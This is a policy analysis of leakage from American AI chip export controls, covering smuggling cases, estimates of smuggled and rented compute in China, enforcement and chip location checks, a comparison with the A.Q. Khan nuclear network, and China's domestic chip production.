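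The checks along the route rely heavily on what the previous owner declares. Customs officers see a label, and Chinese sellers have told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Malaysia has required permits for exports and transit of advanced American chips since July 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US senator urges help for Malaysia to curb chip smuggling* (2025). In June 2026 its customs service seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that the shipper had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a similar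 false declaration that October. Such seizures are small, and the October shipment was worth about half of one percent of what American prosecutors say a single group diverted.

A chip manufacturer often doesn't know who buys its chips after the first customer. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, told a Senate committee that diversion was hard for the company to control because it probably happened at its "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Inspections can also fail. Prosecutors allege that one group showed American inspectors dummy servers after shipping the real ones to China.

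Checks largely stop at the Chinese border, because selling the chips is not a crime in China. CNAS researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, with a total stock of around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024. They warned that these figures were probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

Public records show smaller transactions. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, usually as part of larger contracts with little-known suppliers. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China from 2023 to 2025. These figures cover only cases in which the chip's name appeared on a document,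 so they are a poor guide to the total.

### The Khan network

Nuclear technology leaked in a similar way. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He took home centrifuge designs and a list of the companies that made the parts, and used both to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. From about 1987 his network also sold the technology to others.

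Iran received centrifuge drawings and parts, first in 1987 and again in the mid-1990s. North Korea received roughly two dozen centrifuges, according to the memoir of Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president. Libya, the most ambitious customer, bought 20 complete centrifuges and parts for about 200 more, ordered 10,000 of a better model, and received documents describing a nuclear weapon.

Khan's network had workshops and middlemen in several countries, and a company near Kuala Lumpur made thousands of centrifuge parts for it. The company said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry. The parts went to a front company in Dubai, which sent them on. In October 2003 American and European officials diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to an Italian port and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan, whose foreign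 sales had lasted about 16 years, confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

Supplier regimes and national licensing systems existed while A.Q. Khan's network was selling nuclear technology, but each part could pass as ordinary engineering equipment, and Malaysia and Dubai were outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Spies inside the network did more to end it than licensing officers did. A count of the publicly known sales in 2000 would have missed nearly all of the network's sales. Smuggled chips are hard to count mainly for the same reason.

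Libya never ran a working enrichment plant because it lacked engineers who could assemble and operate the equipment it had bought. Chips are easier to use, since a server works much the same in Shenzhen as in Texas and Chinese companies already employ people who know how to use it. But a few dozen chips don't give anyone a new weapon, while one set of centrifuge drawings helped Iran start an industry.

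### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, former sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and former contractor Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to send restricted Nvidia chips to China. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company in Southeast Asia, which could not have stored or used that many, and that brokers took most of them to China. According to *AI Chip Smuggling*, by the British security research institute BISI, the servers travelled through Taiwan and countries such as Malaysia with faked documents.

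On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth man, the Chinese businessman Shuwei Shao, to the case. They allege that the men diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, and its customers (US Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Shao allegedly paid for servers and used his own companies to hide who wanted them. The Justice Department says one of those companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). The three conspiracy charges against Shao carry a combined maximum of 30 years in prison (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026).

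Courts have established much less than prosecutors allege. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which blames "three rogue individuals" and says it stopped dealing with Megaspeed in February 2025. In the indictment, prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth of servers went to China, all in April and May 2025, and allege only in general terms that most of the rest of the headline total did.

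### Megaspeed

Megaspeed was founded in 2023 and became the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, according to press reports cited by C4ADS. It bought at least $4.6 billion worth, including about 136,000 chips. When Nvidia's staff listed the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, they found the equivalent of about 86,000. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000. They may be in China, but some could have been in storage or on their way to a data centre.

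The American investigation was slow. The Commerce Department began it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and federal agents inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, who ran the company at the time. Jensen Huang has said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed because Megaspeed would not open some boxes. The Justice Department then took over, and another 18 months passed before an indictment connected the company to smuggling.

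That indictment names Megaspeed as a beneficiary of the scheme but does not charge it, and the company says its business is lawful. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia either, and the Justice Department says it has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law. Days before the indictment, Huang told Congress that he had seen no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips.

### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) is the most detailed attempt to estimate how much computing power has been smuggled into China. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's computing power and 3 percent of the world's. Near the top of the interval, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power.

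Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, because a smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. The diversion estimate starts outside China, with a database of indictments and press investigations whose cases add up to about 282,000 H100e. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000, so nearly nine-tenths of that figure depends on two cases, neither of which has gone to trial. By contrast, a plea deal supports the figure of 1,776 H100s for Hao Global, another company in the database.

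Some of the alleged chips may never have reached China, and the database omits undiscovered schemes. Epoch AI reduces the known total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then divides it by the share of smuggling it thinks has been discovered. Its central estimate for that share is about 25 percent, based partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. Catching a chip smuggler exposes earlier shipments, so the detection rate should be higher than for drugs, where police mostly find only the shipments they intercept.

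The diversion route gives a median of about 530,000 H100e. At a detection rate of 25 percent, that implies about 130,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100e arrived. The table shows how the total changes with the detection rate, both if 130,000 arrived and if all the allegations are true.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total if 130,000 H100e arrived | Total if all 282,000 arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
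| 25% | 520,000 | 1.1 million |
| 60% | 220,000 | 470,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 | 350,000 |

These are simple divisions, whereas Epoch AI drew thousands of random values for each uncertain quantity. They still show that the estimate depends most on the detection rate, which nobody can observe. Epoch AI's main text gives a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent for this rate, but a footnote puts the upper end at 60 percent. The difference would mostly affect the low end of the diversion estimate.

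Epoch AI's resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. Middle values of about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each give a total of 120,000. Epoch AI also assumes that about 18 percent of smuggled chips bypass these sellers, which raises the total to nearly 150,000. For the months in 2025 when the United States blocked the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China, it allows for much larger sellers. The *Financial Times* had reported sales of more than $1 billion in about three months, with one company handling almost $400 million.

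The resale route gives a median of 700,000 H100e, which is encouragingly close to the diversion figure. But the two routes are not fully independent, because five cases appear in both sets of evidence and Supermicro servers were popular with the sellers the *Financial Times* investigated. Some errors in the press reports would therefore push both estimates in the same direction.

Epoch AI had treated Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases because earlier reports named Nvidia and another server maker as Megaspeed's suppliers. In the December 2026 indictment, however, prosecutors say that some of the diverted Supermicro servers were for Megaspeed. If the missing Megaspeed chips include any from those servers, Epoch AI's database counts them twice. The indictment makes large-scale smuggling more likely, but it could lower the estimate of how many chips were involved.

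### Other estimates of smuggling

CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, added an estimate of 312,000 H100 equivalents for 2025. Its total for the two years is 452,000, with a range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million.

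| Estimate | 2024 (H100e) | 2025 (H100e) | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

CNAS and ChinaTalk have different figures for 2024, though both are based on CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk counted each chip as a full H100, while Epoch AI converted the CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100 equivalents because about a third of the chips were older, slower A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI's estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because it assumes that more of the smuggled chips were B200s, a newer Nvidia model that ChinaTalk rates at about two and a half H100s.

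The similarity of the three results is only limited confirmation, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its resale route. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 was 240,000 before the Supermicro charges, and that one case raised it by 30 percent. Another indictment of that size could raise any of the three estimates by a similar amount.

Trade statistics are a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, the $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 200,000 H100 equivalents.

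Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, as the chemical weapons inspectors found. Malaysia may record goods as exports to Hong Kong or Singapore if they go there first, while China lists the country they originally came from. Many servers also contain no AI chips. Still, $3.2 billion is a large gap for recording differences to explain, and the false labels that Malaysian customs found would produce this kind of gap. The data are consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia but don't prove it.

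### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting time on servers in Malaysia, sending its data there and bringing back the trained model, which is only a file. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build models in data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's government was checking the story.

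American rules generally allowed chip rentals, as long as the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not intend a forbidden use. Epoch AI therefore left rented chips out of its estimate.

ChinaTalk has the main public estimate of the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, about 1.03 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up known and suspected projects, the largest of which is a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It also counted Tencent and Alibaba projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia, made allowances for American and European data centres, and multiplied the result to cover rentals it had not found. That last step is close to guesswork, because none of the four biggest American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk how much of their computing power served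 Chinese firms.

| Source of China's computing power | ChinaTalk's median (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

The four add up to about 2.8 million H100e. On these figures, more than half of the computing power available to Chinese companies came from leakage, and most of that was rented. The calculation predates the November 2026 rule that requires a licence for large rentals, and it is too early to know how much that rule will cut them.

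ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because signals take time to travel long distances. That seems wrong. Training needs fast links between the chips, which sit in the same building, and it makes little difference if the engineer is 3,000 kilometres away. A commenter on the article made the same objection and said Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle. Those restrictions would affect some projects, but a company can train on public text without breaking them.

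Renting still leaves the United States with some control, because the data-centre owner can see who its customers are and cut them off, while nobody can recall a smuggled chip. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in a CNAS commentary that the United States should rent chips to China instead of selling them. Their argument depends on cloud companies checking their customers and telling the government what they find. The Biden administration proposed such a requirement in January 2024, and ChinaTalk supports adopting it.

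### How much leakage undermines the controls

Supporters of export controls can reply that leaky controls still have an effect. Smuggling is expensive, it involves only a small share of the world's chips, and large clusters are harder to build from smuggled chips.

The evidence on price mostly supports the view that export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips. One broker's customer paid $120 million for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 a chip, when the usual price was about $30,000. Epoch AI puts typical black-market prices at one and a half to two times the manufacturer's. But the *Financial Times* reported in September 2024 that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests that any shortage was not severe. A rich company can also pay double if the alternative is a much worse chip. CNAS counted 22 notable models built entirely in China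 by 2025, and only two of them were trained on Chinese chips.

Smugglers probably find it hard to supply a very large cluster. Many of the Chinese sellers reporters interviewed offered dozens or hundreds of chips at a time, and one described a single order of 2,000. Nvidia doesn't repair smuggled chips, which matters more in a cluster of 50,000, where some fail every day. China's own large sites are also far behind. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Renting weakens this argument, because a legal customer can get thousands of new chips in one building, with full technical support.

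The supporters' best point is that only a small share of chips leak. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China made itself. That count relies partly on customs records, which may miss chips that smugglers declared as something else, but adding the estimated 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips would not bring China close to the American total. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, so a fixed stock of smuggled chips becomes a smaller share each year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100e of the AI chips it makes for Google, three times the amount estimated to have been smuggled over two years.

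These are good reasons to think that leaky controls have preserved much of the American lead in computing power. They are much less reassuring if the aim is to stop anyone from building a dangerous system. At full speed, the 2,400 H100s in that one order would need about five days to perform 10^24 operations, the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Anyone with 3 percent of the world's chips would be badly placed in a race but could still do many such training runs. Grunewald and Aird add that rogue states and terrorist groups may want chips too. These groups would need far fewer chips than a Chinese technology company does, and could use the same front companies.

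### Enforcement

The Bureau of Industry and Security has had little money to stop this leakage. CNAS reported in June 2025 that the bureau's budget was $191 million, of which about $55 million went to enforcing export controls. The smugglers in three reported cases probably made about $140 million in profit. Enforcement funding had fallen in real terms even though the bureau had taken on sanctions against Russia and the chip rules in 2022. For several years it had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, who could not have inspected dozens of data centres or counted the chips in them.

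For the 2026 financial year, the White House asked Congress for $313 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, 64 percent more than the year before. CNAS argued that more enforcement would pay for itself, because several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. That assumes the government can collect the penalties. It can seize the assets of an American server maker, but it may recover little from a fugitive or a front company in Kuala Lumpur.

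CNAS also proposed paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty. A similar scheme at the American financial regulator has led to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. Smuggling chips on this scale takes warehouse workers, accountants and sales staff, so many people know about it. Offering them a reward could be a cheaper way to uncover smuggling than hiring more inspectors. Senators introduced a bill for such a scheme in April 2025.

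The bureau also has no full record of who owns each chip after its first sale. Grunewald and Aird recommended a register of restricted chips outside the United States, with random inspections. CNAS similarly proposed requiring owners to notify the bureau when they export or resell a chip. A register would have shown much earlier that Megaspeed owned more chips than its data centres held. Smugglers would submit false entries, but inspectors could check those entries against the chips on site.

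### Location checks on chips

Software could also let an owner prove that a chip is not in China, as CNAS recommends. One common design relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server in, say, Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal cannot have travelled more than 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It cannot be in mainland China, which is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore at its nearest point. A smuggler could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip look further away.

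Checking chips' locations remotely has weaknesses. Someone might extract a chip's secret key and use it to answer the check from a computer in Singapore while the chip was in Shenzhen. An offline chip wouldn't answer, and officials would have to decide whether it had been smuggled or had lost power. Chips already sold would need new software, which a smuggler has no reason to install.

CNAS thinks the bureau could require regular proof of chips' location as a condition of export licences without a new law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips, and the administration's AI plan that July recommended exploring the idea. Nvidia opposes mandatory controls built into its chips, but in December 2025 it announced location-monitoring software. Because customers can choose not to install it, the software mostly helps honest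 owners find their own chips.

China also objects to the idea. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had tracking or remote shutdown features, which Nvidia denied. This distrust gives Chinese companies another reason to prefer domestic chips, and buyers elsewhere may share some of it.

Location checks would help most against the smuggling of new chips through countries like Malaysia. They would not stop companies from renting chips abroad, because a check would correctly locate a chip in Johor even if a company in Beijing were renting it to train a model.

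## Domestic substitutes for restricted technology

A country that cannot import, smuggle or rent a technology can try to build its own. The best historical evidence on how often this works comes from the gas centrifuge, now the usual machine for making nuclear bomb fuel.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, while a bomb usually needs about 90 percent. A centrifuge spins uranium gas in a cylinder so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. Engineers pass that gas through more centrifuges until it is rich enough.

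### How centrifuges became easy to build

During the Second World War, the United States enriched much of its uranium by gaseous diffusion, a bulkier method than the centrifuge. The diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered 44 acres and employed some 12,000 people. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argued that this image of enrichment was long out of date. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, reproduces Kemp's estimate that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough fuel for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

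Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. According to Nextgov's *Expert*, Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and resources, which many or most of today's developing countries could arguably match. The counts vary slightly between sources. Kemp's abstract refers to twenty countries, and former British ambassador Jenkins writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty had no outside help.

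More countries became able to build centrifuges because their skills grew while the technology they needed stayed the same. A bomb needs the same material today as it did in 1960, so a crude centrifuge from the 1960s is still good enough. Meanwhile, machine tools improved, the designs became public and more countries trained engineers. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Export officials could not effectively withhold any of the materials the basic machine needs, and a small secret plant is hard to detect.

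Kemp wanted to keep export controls. They still limit access to faster centrifuges and to other ways of making bomb fuel, and they add to the problems of governments that run research badly. Poor management caused Libya's failure to build a bomb, and possibly Iraq's. But most countries that could build a bomb, such as Sweden and Italy, chose not to, so Kemp wanted governments to pay more attention to why a country might want one.

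### What the critics add

Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, is more positive about controls. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, he argues that A.Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network slowed its customers down. Khan had stolen incomplete plans for a difficult design that Urenco had already abandoned. Neither he nor his customers had the tacit knowledge behind it, the practical skill that engineers learn by doing and cannot easily write down. The customers also used the same parts, which gave intelligence agencies a trail to follow and later helped them sabotage Iran's plant.

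Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries that developed simple ones themselves took an average of two. This is good evidence that buying a design on the black market can be a mistake. It also supports Kemp's case, because a country that built a simple machine without using the black market would have finished sooner and left fewer clues.

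Another objection is that new nuclear powers have become rarer. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, counts seven countries that acquired the bomb between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014, a period in which South Africa also gave up its weapons. Gheorghe attributes the decline to tighter control of supply. In the early Cold War, sellers competed for customers, and buyers could play them off against each other. Later the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to restrain the sellers, and after 1991 the United States could do so largely alone.

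If centrifuges were becoming easier to build throughout this period, the decline needs an explanation. Gheorghe's is plausible, and so is Kemp's, that most governments did not want a bomb. The counts cannot show which is right, because Gheorghe deliberately sets aside the question of why countries want nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also took effect in 1970, near the start of the decline.

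### Why chips are a harder case

Kemp's argument depends on a fixed requirement, but the requirement for AI chips isn't fixed if the aim is to keep up with a rival. Nvidia's best chip in 2017 performed about 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and its best chip in 2024, the B200, performed 2,250 trillion, about 18 times as many. A Chinese company could improve its chips every year and still be far behind. For an American official who wants to preserve a lead, the history of centrifuges is therefore less discouraging than it looks.

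The comparison with centrifuges is closer if the aim is to prevent a particular dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, because the computing needed for that ability does not rise as chips improve. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models what happens after a leading laboratory demonstrates such an ability. In its model, hardware gets cheaper, algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so reproducing the ability costs less each year and more people have reason to try. Controls therefore weaken even if nobody changes them, much as they did for centrifuges.

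Making advanced chips is much harder than building a small centrifuge plant. An advanced chip factory costs billions of dollars and depends on suppliers in several countries. China may eventually manage without foreign suppliers, but few other countries could even try. For American officials, domestic substitution in chipmaking is therefore mainly a concern about China. A terrorist group is far more likely to rent or steal computing power than to make its own chips.

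### What Chinese factories can make

The telecommunications company Huawei designs China's leading AI chips under the name Ascend. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) now makes most of them, because American rules stopped Huawei from using TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips.

SMIC's main handicap is lithography, the step in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon disc called a wafer. Light with a shorter wavelength draws finer lines. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, which China cannot buy. SMIC uses older machines and exposes the same layer of the chip several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time. This works, but each extra step costs money and can introduce defects that ruin the chip.

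Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an analysis for Epoch AI, put SMIC's reported yield below 50 percent and TSMC's at 90 percent for similar chips. At those yields, each working chip would cost SMIC nearly twice as much even if its wafers cost the same as TSMC's. These figures date from July 2025, and SMIC has probably improved since, though reliable yield data are hard to find.

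Blablová and Rahman conclude that Chinese chips are catching up, from about a tenth of the speed of the best Western chips in 2018 to a third in 2025. The result depends heavily on the starting year. Their figures for the chips that Nvidia and Huawei actually sold in quantity show the gap widening after 2020:

| Year | Nvidia's leading chip (trillion 16-bit operations a second) | Huawei's leading chip | Nvidia's advantage |
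|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A100: 312 | Ascend 910A: 256 | 1.2 times |
| 2022 | H100: 989 | Ascend 910B: 376 | 2.6 times |
| 2024 | B200: 2,250 | Ascend 910C: 752 | 3.0 times |

TSMC made the 910A before the American restrictions, which probably explains why Huawei was so close to Nvidia in 2020. The newer Ascend 950 series is roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures, according to AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). That is progress, but the H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100 from 2022.

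Huawei compensates for its slower chips by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs, which on paper match the arithmetic speed of about 128 Nvidia B200s. The system uses more electricity, because a B200 does about twice as much arithmetic per watt. Huawei's software is also weaker. Nvidia's programming tools, CUDA, date from 2007, while Huawei introduced its equivalent in 2019. Developers complain that the Huawei tools crash and are poorly documented. Many Chinese companies have therefore used Ascends to run models and kept their Nvidia chips for training.

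Memory may now limit China's production of AI chips more than processors do. Nearly all high-bandwidth memory comes from two South Korean companies and one American company, and the United States has restricted sales of it to China since December 2024. CXMT, China's main memory manufacturer, is trying to produce its own, but Chinese factories can probably still make more AI processors than they can equip with memory. If so, a rise in SMIC's output would not bring a matching rise in finished chips until CXMT caught up.

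Figures for Chinese factory capacity need careful reading, partly because they can include every kind of chip. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that SMIC's monthly capacity grew from 1.02 million to 1.12 million wafers in the year to September 2026, counted as eight-inch wafers. That total includes simple chips for cars and household appliances, so it is little help in estimating how many AI chips SMIC can make.

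Some of the supply that analysts call domestic came from TSMC in Taiwan. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC unknowingly made more than two million Ascend processors for companies acting on Huawei's behalf. That would be enough for about a million 910C chips, which contain two processors each. Huawei's sales therefore overstate what SMIC could make at the time, and Huawei may find it harder to grow once that stock runs out.

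### What market share leaves out

Huawei's sales have nevertheless grown quickly. It reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024. In the first half of 2026 it shipped 572,000 AI chips in China, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44 percent. These figures are from the market research company IDC, cited in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

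| Supplier | Share of AI chips shipped in China, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% |
| Huawei | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |
| Others | 19% |

Before the restrictions, Nvidia had 90 to 95 percent of the Chinese market. Chinese suppliers' share can rise simply because Nvidia sells less, so the change since then doesn't measure how far China has replaced American chips. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 from the previous year, while Huawei's rose by less than 272,000. Other Chinese suppliers made up some of the difference, but total shipments could still have grown slowly or even shrunk while the Chinese share rose.

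Counting chips also ignores their speed. If every Huawei chip had been a 910C and every Nvidia chip an H20, Huawei would have supplied about 81 percent of the two companies' combined computing power. If Nvidia's chips had all been H200s, Huawei's share would have been 39 percent. The real mix was probably between these two cases. IDC's figures leave out rented chips and probably most smuggled ones.

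If each ran at the 910C's rated speed, Huawei's 572,000 chips would provide about as much computing power as 435,000 H100s. That is about a fifth of what Broadcom shipped for Google in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Huawei is therefore far from able to supply a Chinese AI industry the size of America's.

The same chips are more than enough to defeat the other aim, keeping dangerous training from happening anywhere. At full speed, about 510 Ascend 910Cs could perform 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's limit for a training run, in 30 days. Even if real training needed five times as many chips, Huawei shipped enough in six months for more than 200 clusters of that size.

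China's government has also limited imports. AP reports that by the time President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, Beijing had switched to encouraging Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Nvidia therefore lost sales because of American restrictions, Chinese policy, and improvements in Huawei's chips, and market shares don't show how much each contributed.

Forecasts of China's AI chip market have also been unreliable. Bernstein, a brokerage firm, estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 percent of the market in 2025 and predicted that Nvidia's share would fall to 8 percent in 2026. IDC put Nvidia's share in the first half of 2026 at more than four times that forecast, though the two firms may measure the market differently. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that domestic suppliers together had passed half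 the market by July, but that Nvidia's chips still dominated the training of the most advanced models.

### What the controls did to Chinese companies

Economists have tried to measure directly how export controls affect Chinese companies. Most use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much affected companies and similar unaffected ones changed after a control began. The method works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the control.

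The most useful study, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), examines a 2007 American rule that required licences for certain civilian goods if the exporter knew they were for military use in China. The Commerce Department's draft covered 77 categories of goods, but the department dropped 18 of them after a review. The study compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only goods in the dropped categories.

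The rule cut affected companies' imports of the restricted goods from the United States by 89.5 percent. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. The affected companies' spending on research and development rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Chinese companies that supplied them with the restricted goods filed 361 percent more patents on related technology.

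The 361 percent figure is large because few suppliers had filed such patents before. Their chance of filing at least one in a given year rose by only 4.4 percentage points. The two groups also may not have been on the same path, because officials kept goods on the list partly for their military value, and Beijing had its own reasons to support research in those fields. Liu and colleagues adjust for companies' earlier growth, research and patents, and they find the response mainly in private companies, which makes a state campaign a less likely explanation.

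Studies of the Entity List, the American trade blacklist, are less consistent. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examined the accounts of 149 listed Chinese companies from 2012 to 2024. Listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent, but had no significant effect on solvency, the ability to pay debts.

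The finding on solvency is weak because Albertson and colleagues included only companies with at least three years of data after listing, which excludes any that collapsed in the first year. The revenue figure may instead overstate the damage because, as they acknowledge, they cannot tell from their data whether a listed company moved its business to a new, unlisted one.

Research on innovation gives conflicting results:

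| Study | Companies on the Entity List | Effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 182 companies with patents, 2006–2021 | Fewer patents, and of lower quality |
| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Manufacturers on Chinese stock markets | Research intensity up 16.58% the next year |
| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | Companies on Chinese stock markets, 2017–2022 | More patents and more research |
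| Yu and colleagues | Companies on Chinese stock markets, 2010–2017 | Less innovation at first, more research later |

*Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, traces the entire fall in patents to companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies that already had many patents had a smaller fall. Chinese companies in fields that supplied technology to the restricted ones filed slightly more patents, which fits the growth that Liu and colleagues found among suppliers.

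The increase in research intensity in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* may be partly due to lower sales. Research intensity usually means research spending divided by sales, so if a company's sales fell by 14 percent and its research spending stayed the same, its intensity would rise by about 16 percent. Albertson and colleagues found losses of revenue, so some of the increase could have occurred without any greater research effort.

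*The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* partly avoids this problem because it also counts patents. It finds the increase mainly in companies that faced strong competition and high costs. *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, by Yu, Wang and Zhang, could reconcile the results. It finds that controls first hurt innovation by lowering the quality of imports and squeezing research budgets, and later push companies to do more research themselves. A study that ends soon after the listings would therefore find more harm than one that follows companies for longer.

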